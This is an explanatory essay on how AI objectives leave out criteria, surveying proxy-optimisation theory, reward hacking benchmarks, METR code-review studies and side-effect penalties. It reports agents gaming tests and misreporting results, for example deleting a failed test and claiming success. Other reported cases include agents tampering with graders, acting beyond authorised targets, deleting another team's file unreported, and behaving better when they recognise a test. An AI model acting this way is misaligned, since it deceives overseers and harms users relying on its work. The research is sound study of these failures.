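The theorems assume that improving any attribute uses up resources that the others could have used. In practice, improving one attribute sometimes improves another. Better insulation in a toaster can save electricity and keep the shell cool, so a search for low electricity use may also protect people's fingers, even if nobody listed safety as a criterion. The search may stop protecting them once it has found the changes that help both attributes and only trade-offs remain. Neth similarly argues that correlations between a proxy and what people want may disappear under optimisation.

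The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. Stopping early can make a large difference. In the recommendation example, nearly all the loss of utility occurs in the last tenth of the proxy score, which can reach at most 14.14. If the system stops at 90% of that maximum, utility is 18.9, close to its own maximum of 20. At 99%, utility is back to about 16, where it began, and at 100% it is 14.14.

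In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which concerns AI systems whose optimisation is limited by a penalty for departing from a default behaviour. Under a mild condition, however little information a proxy can contain about what the designer wants, some proxy, optimised at the right strength, does better than the default.

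Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of full optimisation in which a highly capable system maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores better when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds and risks a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues try to measure how hard it is to rule out every such failure by the number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy needs. Their lower bound is d/p. The denominator, p, is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. The numerator, d, compares the value the designer requires with the value she would get if the system optimised an arbitrary objective. They suggest that a coding agent might need millions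 or billions of terabytes of this information, which nobody could supply.

But the bound is very sensitive to inputs that nobody knows. Suppose p is one in a million, the designer requires a value of 0.5 on a scale up to 1, and an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.01. Then d is about 2.3 bits, and the bound is 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. The basic theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets a system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's preferences usually have much more structure than that.

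Whether strong optimisation does harm also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that treats each candidate's proxy score as its true value plus an error. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme true values, the candidates with the highest scores are very good, and further optimisation helps. If extreme errors are more common, the top scores come mostly from error. Further optimisation is then useless or harmful, and in some cases the expected true value falls without limit.

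Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in the many respects that a proxy leaves unconstrained. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, since nobody can write down the true goal. This uncertainty justifies caution, but it doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one.

### Can any incomplete proxy be safe?

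*Reward hacking* is specification gaming by a system that learns from a reward or is scored by one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a proxy rules it out completely in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

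An incomplete proxy can pass this test. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room. It scores some plans equally when the owner prefers one of them, but it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

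The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy scores them 0.6 and 0.5, so it prefers the first, although their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use every policy, including random ones, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result also holds if the robot considers only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy. If the robot must choose from a finite list of different policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

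A proxy can also fail because its weights are wrong, as with the hungry creature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible range is bounded, then for every state on this frontier, some proxy that rises with every attribute leads to an outcome no better than that state. In the paper's example, an AI system running a restaurant may sacrifice customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals, even though its proxy counts both.

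In the recommendation example, the state (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and has a utility of only 10, so a proxy that counted all four attributes could do worse than one that left out two. But its weights would have to be very lopsided. If the designer gave revenue and engagement quality twice the weight of diversity and well-being, full optimisation would still end with a utility of about 19. In this case, leaving out diversity and well-being is a much more serious mistake than giving them half the weight of the other two.

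Cross and colleagues also prove that a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Their example is a railway junction with four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The proxy scores three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest score. They point out that such proxies may be unnatural and that their theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one.

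The same caution applies to Skalse and colleagues' result. Their definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small and however unlikely a search is to find it. It even counts the possibility that a dishwashing robot solves climate change, which would score badly on dishes but well with its owner. Similarly, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives conditions under which the best policy for an incomplete reward is strictly worse than the best policy for the complete one, but the difference may be small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what a designer would worry about. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy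 does.

Some errors in a proxy can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score above its average. If the reward correctly gives mediocre outputs a mediocre score, the model may produce them so often that its progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly scores them as bad can help the model reach excellent outputs sooner.

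Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability by no means guarantees hacking, and that researchers need extensive experiments to learn when hacking happens and how much harm it causes. Their impression in 2022 was that developers who took some care had usually been able to avoid hacking.

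## What does the record of specification gaming show?

Skalse and colleagues left it to experiments to show how often systems exploit faulty objectives and how much harm results. The best-known evidence is a list of cases announced in 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI* by Victoria Krakovna, first author of DeepMind's article on the flipped brick. Krakovna merged other people's collections of unintended AI behavior and added a form so that anyone could submit a missing case. The entries include learning agents that exploited a reward function and evolutionary algorithms that exploited a fitness function.

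Probably the most famous case is CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used these points as the reward when it trained an agent on the game in 2016. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent outscored human players.

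### Why a list of cases gives no failure rate

Krakovna calls specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" and limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list therefore leaves out much of the damage that forgotten criteria probably do. If nobody scores toasters on how easy they are to clean, a search may well produce one that is hard to clean, which would count as a suboptimal solution rather than a hack.

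The list of specification gaming cases can't show how often the problem occurs, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed, found interesting and reported. It leaves out training runs in which the agent did its job. A hundred cases could come from a thousand runs, a failure rate of 10%, or from ten million, a rate of 0.001%. Dull or unnoticed failures are missing too, so an estimate based on the list could be too high or too low. One reader praised the list as a "proof of concept" for explaining safety problems, which is a sound use of it.

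A longer list of incidents doesn't show how common reward hacking is. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents that people described on GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, with the warning that these are "Reports, not verified events". A language model sorted them into fourteen overlapping categories and put 217 of them, or 6%, under reward hacking. That figure is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many uses of AI agents produced no complaint.

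Estimating how often agents misbehave requires a count of all the cases in which they could have. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, started from 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. The 2% figure covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of work, but unlike the length of a list of known cases, it can fall as agents improve.

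### Omission, bad measurement and interference

Even a perfect count of gaming would not be a count of forgotten criteria, because a system can game an objective in three ways:

- **Omission:** the objective leaves out a criterion.
- **Bad measurement:** the objective includes the criterion, but the quantity that stands for it can be high when the criterion isn't met.
- **Interference:** the system changes the grader, or changes what the grader sees.

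To distinguish forgotten criteria from other causes of specification gaming, we can imagine that everything the designer meant to score is measured perfectly and that nothing can tamper with the grader. If the bad behaviour would still score well, the designer has omitted a criterion.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses a set of small puzzle worlds that happens to include an example of each. In Sokoban, the agent must push a box aside to reach a goal, and it can push the box where it can never be retrieved. This is an omission, which better measurement wouldn't fix, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the box. In a grid version of the boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and it can collect them by stepping back and forth over one arrow. A perfect measure of progress around the track would give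 no points for this. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. This is interference, because the bucket would be useless if the agent couldn't alter what it and the grader observe.

By this test, the boat in the lagoon is mainly a case of bad measurement. The researchers remembered that the boat should race, but they used the game's points to measure racing, and the points were a poor measure. The flipped brick is a similar case, since the reward covered grasping but measured it badly. But even a perfect measure of racing would have given a high score to a boat that won while on fire. If anyone cared about the state of the boats, the reward omitted that criterion.

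Sorting failures into forgotten criteria, bad measurements and interference with the grader depends on what the designer had in mind, which people sometimes can't say. Interference is also arguably a case of forgetting the criterion "don't tamper with the grader". The three are still worth separating because they need different fixes. A better sensor can fix a bad measurement, and a locked grader can prevent interference, but neither will show a designer a criterion that she never thought about. Faults in graders also tend to recur. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives eight recurring flaw patterns from past incidents and turns them into a checklist for people who build tests of AI agents. A checklist is much less likely to contain a criterion that matters for only one task.

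Of the three, only omission is a forgotten criterion in the strict sense, and it is also the easiest to miss. Unlike an agent that edits its own grade, which has plainly done something wrong, an agent that ignores an unscored criterion may have done exactly what somebody asked, and its work may look fine.

### What software tests leave out

In software, we can measure how much written criteria leave out, because both automated tests and a project's maintainers can judge the same code. The tests check whether the code does what somebody asked for. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, also care whether other people can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whatever else occurs to them when they look at it.

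*Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares test results with human review on a small scale. METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's work passed the tests written by human developers 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be added to the projects without changes.

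Four of those 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had faults in formatting or similar details, and two had other quality problems. Only one failed to do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to do these tasks from scratch.

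The agent never saw the tests, so it couldn't have tailored its code to them, and METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. Submissions that failed the tests had documentation and style problems about as often as those that passed, so passing indicated very little about documentation or style. Only four submissions passed, though, so the percentages could easily have come out differently. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

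METR's larger study of March 2026 addressed several of these weaknesses and measures omission more cleanly than any study so far. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real past problems from open-source projects and grades the results by running tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a machine had written each change.

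Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so they would reject some changes however good the code was. To allow for this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the best possible result and divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the correction, the difference would have been about 35 points.

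The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards, some broke other parts of the software, and some didn't solve the original problem. Only the first group, the complaints about quality, clearly involves an omitted criterion, because tests of what code does aren't meant to check whether people can read it. When a change passes the tests without solving the problem, the tests have measured a stated criterion badly, so some of the 24 points reflect bad measurement rather than omission.

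METR's instructions had the opposite effect, because they asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault among the passing submissions in METR's smaller study. A normal review would have counted missing tests too, so we can't treat 24 points as an upper limit on what the benchmark omits.

The difference also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Part of this variation may be chance, since one person reviewed all the pytest changes, but we would also expect it if each project had its own unwritten criteria. In that case, no single correction to the automated score would suit every project.

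The five models in the study date from between mid-2024 and late 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR cautions that these estimates are less stable than those from earlier research using the same method, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrower range of lengths. The study doesn't show that such models were unable to write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after the maintainers objected.

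An omitted criterion doesn't always get worse as scores rise. METR observed that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which the tests don't check. The theorems about omitted attributes assume that the system has already made every improvement it can without making another attribute worse, and these models evidently hadn't.

### Visible rewards and hidden objectives

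Human review is slow and noisy. In an artificial world, a researcher can write down the omitted criterion, hide it from the agent and compute exactly how well the agent does on it. For example, each of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzle worlds gives the agent a visible reward, and some also keep a hidden score that includes the designer's safety objective.

Çağatan and Zhao adapted these worlds, which DeepMind researchers designed in 2017 for simpler learning agents, so that language models could play them as text. They tested four models over 100 episodes each, with at most 50 moves per episode. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, and nothing about the goal or the safety objective. Two of the models obtained these average scores:

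| World | GPT-5-mini, visible | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a hazard, and the visible reward penalises the agent for taking it only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. Sokoban is the closest match to a forgotten criterion. All four models lost between 6 and 10 points there once the score took account of the box, though Çağatan and Zhao attach less importance to these smaller differences.

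The two scores in Boat Race use different scales, so it is more useful to compare the models with each other than to compare one model's two scores. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow. GPT-5-mini also earned less of the visible reward than Qwen did, so its behaviour looks more like poor play than exploitation.

High scores on the hidden objective can also be misleading. In another environment, the agent is supposed to accept that it may be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden objective there because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect and moved straight onto it.

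If nobody has explained a task to an agent, its failure may not count as gaming. To test whether missing instructions caused the failure, Çağatan and Zhao told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without any explanation. They conclude that missing instructions aren't the main cause. But the instruction closed over half of the gap between the two models, which suggests that much of this model's failure came from not knowing what it was supposed to do.

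The training experiments are stronger evidence, because they show what happens when a search raises the visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the largest model earned about 40 on the visible reward in Absent Supervisor and about 25 on the hidden score. In Boat Race, the two larger models learned to step back and forth, earning about 22 on the visible reward and close to zero on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned a visible reward of 24 by completing laps, so the visible reward hardly distinguished completing laps from stepping back and forth.

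Çağatan and Zhao also tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, finer credit for individual steps and a bonus for randomness, but none of these removed the problem. They attribute it to the models' initial competence, since a model that can immediately find a rewarding move has little incentive to try others. In one world where the visible reward was the whole objective, training worked well for models of every size, but in another such world most of the models learned to walk into water. Because these are toy worlds and small models, the results show how a difference between the scores can arise but not how large it is in commercial systems.

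### The newest models cheat less

In a December TechRadar article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The standfirst includes the question "The end of reward hacking?"

The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios use 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the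 agent should have respected. Some of the results are:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

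The intervals around these numbers are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models means little. The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain. OpenAI's own tests also point to an improvement. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

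Reported rates of cheating depend heavily on the tasks and on how hard auditors look for it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of one set of logs and 3.4% of another set of successful attempts.

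Agents also cheat more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

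### Does less cheating mean fewer omitted criteria?

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, someone asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Sparing that file, like sparing the vase in the robot's path, is a criterion too obvious to mention. An agent that checks who is using the file before deleting it supplies the missing criterion itself, as the human worker does when she walks around the vase. The low rates for the newest models are therefore evidence that they act on some criteria that people leave unsaid.

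But Gray Swan could count the deletion as cheating only because somebody had already thought of the other team. Such a test covers criteria that the tester knows about but the agent's instructions leave out. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) comes closer to the harder case of unforeseen criteria by planting detectable exploits in computer tasks and checking whether a prompt can prevent exploits it wasn't written to cover. Even there, the person who planted the exploit knows about it, and no benchmark can score an agent on a criterion that nobody involved has thought of.

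Adding prohibitions to the instructions has had mixed results. Kouremetis gave agents a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and warned them that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test, and four models cheated more under some prompts.

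A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In the tentative analysis *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice placed Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On a different programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did much of its work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

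Even if agents stopped cheating completely, the objectives would still have the same gaps. The flaws that Wang and colleagues look for are in the benchmarks, whether or not any agent exploits them. More importantly, the omissions that METR measured involve no cheating. An agent that writes correct but unreadable code hasn't deceived anyone or crossed any boundary, so it could score 0% on Gray Swan's benchmark and still have half of its work rejected. The newest models may well do better, but finding out would mean asking maintainers to review their code, as METR did with models that are now more than a year old.

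## Can the missing criteria be supplied without listing them?

Several research groups have kept the written objective short and tried to infer the rest of what people want from the present state of the world, the circumstances in which the designer wrote the objective, or people's reactions to what a system does. Language models are another source, because they learn from text in which people discuss what matters to them. These methods try to prevent damage, whereas repeatedly revising a proxy depends on somebody noticing it.

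### Penalties for changing the world

A robot that disturbs as little as possible will spare a vase even if nobody mentioned vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward, so that at each step the robot receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the robot's action, and s′ is the *baseline* state the designer compares s with. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much departures matter.

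One choice for d is *relative reachability*, which measures lost options. Let R(s; x) be how easily the robot can get from state s to state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Then

d(s; s′) = the average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a robot can stand in any of four places in a room that contains one vase. The room has eight possible states, four with the vase intact and four with it broken. The robot can reach all eight while the vase is intact but only four once it is broken. If R is 1 for every state the robot can reach and 0 for the rest, breaking the vase gives d = 4/8 = 0.5. In the earlier example, going through the vase saved a tenth of a second. If the robot loses one point per second and receives the penalty once, any β above 0.2 makes it go around. If breaking eggs also gives d = 0.5, a robot that earns 50 points for an omelette will still break them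 as long as β is below 100. The designer can therefore choose any β between 0.2 and 100 without having to mention vases or eggs.

Some older measures gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability does better, but in this simple version each broken vase halves the number of reachable states. The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so the robot has almost no reason to avoid breaking an eleventh.

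Choosing a baseline is harder. An obvious candidate is the robot's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the robot took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

Another candidate is the state that would exist if the robot had never done anything. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that will carry it to destruction, the robot takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

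Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each state with the one that would have followed if the robot had skipped only its latest action, and project both states forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both faults in their small grid worlds. The baseline can still fail when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash as soon as the driving system stopped steering, the system is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone has to understand the task to specify it.

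The experiments also relied on information that a forgetful designer wouldn't have. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted.

Even with a good baseline, the penalty does little to distinguish changes people mind from changes they don't. An agent that frees up shared storage has to delete files, and every deletion rules out some future states, whether the file is abandoned or another team needs it. Relative reachability gives all states equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps using human feedback, but the missing criteria would then have to come from people again.

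### What an unbroken vase reveals

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to use the way people have left their surroundings to infer which changes they would mind. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests she took care not to break it.

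To see how strong this evidence is, suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 30% chance of breaking it each time she crossed the room, while someone who cared would never break it. If Alice were equally likely to care or not at first, the odds that she cares would be only about 1.4 to 1 after one crossing that left the vase intact. After ten such crossings, they would be about 35 to 1.

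For each candidate reward function θ, the algorithm calculates p(s₀ | θ), the probability that a person whose preferences match θ would have left the world in the state s₀ that the robot finds. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀. It then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most likely, taking into account a prior belief about θ. The robot pursues a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the written one.

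This approach can distinguish changes that people want from damage. In one test, a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running, but the written reward was only for reaching a door. One of the two spare batteries was already gone and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and the robot delivered the other battery. Two kinds of impact penalty failed this test because they counted using up the battery as damage. In another test, the written reward was zero, but Alice had already put two apples in a basket, and the robot learned from this to pick apples.

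The method fails when Alice's behaviour couldn't have affected the thing she cares about. In one room the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing from its survival and broke it. The impact penalties protected it. Oddly, the robot also spared the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she would have had to walk around the vase. Shah and colleagues give the more serious example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but their actions didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it.

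People also leave things undone for lack of time. If the algorithm wrongly assumes that Alice had 100 steps to pick apples, it infers from the two in the basket that she doesn't much want them. It could likewise infer from a broken smoke alarm that a household doesn't mind fires, when nobody has had time to fix the alarm.

This repair resembles Chvykov's proposal in that the criterion comes from the surroundings, but here a program has to infer it, whereas in Chvykov's proposal the surroundings eliminate designs that fail to meet it. The program can infer preferences only about things it can represent. Shah and colleagues supplied a complete model of how each world worked and a hand-written list of features, assumptions they call unrealistic. The list included the number of broken vases, so the program could infer that breaking them was bad without being told, but someone first had to think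 of counting them.

### The written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret its reward function in light of the circumstances in which it was written, much as courts interpret contracts. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt on the way to a target, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. After she releases it, the robot comes across lava.

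The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the training environment she had in mind. If w is the reward she intends and v is the one she writes, then

P(v | w) ∝ exp(k × the average value, according to w, of the behaviour that v produces in training)

where k represents how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each intended reward: P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) × P(w). Since the training environment had no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't conclude from Alice's silence that she doesn't mind lava.

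Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. If it rates crossing lava as equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the average is zero and it will take any shortcut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious by having it sample plausible rewards and choose the route that looks best when the worst of them applies.

In simple grid worlds the robot reliably avoided lava. The researchers also tried a harder version in which Alice had forgotten that lava might exist and the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The cautious robot still avoided the lava when Alice's reward was a formula fitted directly to those measurements. It did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as grass, dirt or target. Those labels aren't a simple weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had more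 trouble working out which rewards would explain the behaviour in training and how uncertain to be about them.

Of the repairs that don't involve language models, this one comes closest to handling something nobody thought of. But it makes the robot cautious about unfamiliar things in general, without supplying the missing criterion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect it will need to ask the designer questions. In design work, the same caution would rule out strange but excellent candidates, such as the evolved antennas that no expert would have drawn.

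The method can also make an omission worse if the forgotten object was present during training. Suppose the training room contained a vase and the robot broke it because Alice's reward didn't mention it. The method assumes that her reward led to good behaviour in that room, so it treats the broken vase as evidence that she doesn't mind. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that inverse reward design can't prevent side effects if the written reward is already wrong in the training environment.

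*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combining these rewards as evidence of the intended one. This is easier than writing one reward that works everywhere. It should also help with forgotten criteria if the environments differ enough that one contains the lava.

### Learning from people's judgements

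People can recognise many faults that they would never think to list. The user of the Outcome Pump didn't think to forbid an explosion, but he would have rejected the plan at once if he had seen it. Developers use this ability by showing people pairs of results and asking which is better. They then fit a *preference model*, a program that gives every result x a score r(x), so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

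If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then train a system to produce high-scoring results, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

The missing information now comes from the judges, so anything they don't notice stays missing. If judges compare toasters by looking at photographs of toast, their choices contain no information about the insulation, and the score fitted to those choices need not depend on it. A strong search will then sacrifice insulation for browning. The system may also learn to exploit what the judges can't see. DeepMind's article on the flipped brick mentions a robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the judges think it had succeeded.

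Developers sometimes know that judges can't assess a criterion well. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic wanted its first assistant in 2021 to be helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022 its researchers collected human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness but didn't focus on honesty, because they thought other techniques might train it better. This seems sensible, since a judge can often tell whether an answer is useful or offensive without knowing whether it is true.

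Judges also see only some of the situations a system will meet. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues doubted that human oversight would reliably teach an agent a general habit of avoiding side effects, and expected a built-in penalty to work better. That was reasonable for agents that knew nothing beyond a grid world. A language model has much more to generalise from, because it has read millions of descriptions of people minding when things break.

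### Rules and reasons

Today's language models can supply many missing criteria on request. If someone asks one what could go wrong when a robot carries a box across a living room, the answer will probably include knocking over a vase. Developers therefore have less need to describe what people want, and can concentrate on getting the model to act on the criteria it can already supply.

Anthropic does this partly through a *constitution*, a document that describes how its model Claude should behave and why. RLHF Book traces the idea to December 2022, when the constitution was a plain list of principles. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long explanation of the company's reasoning. It favours good values and judgement over strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping to make biological weapons.

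The constitution argues that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rule writers can't anticipate every situation, and following a rule can do harm when it defeats the rule's purpose. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a bad rule. A model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, may come to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

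Teaching a model the reasons behind its rules is an attempt to deal with forgotten criteria. A rule against deleting files marked "in use" doesn't cover a file that nobody has marked. A model that understands the reason for the rule, that other people may depend on the file, could check with them before deleting it. The disadvantage is that nobody can predict exactly what the model will do.

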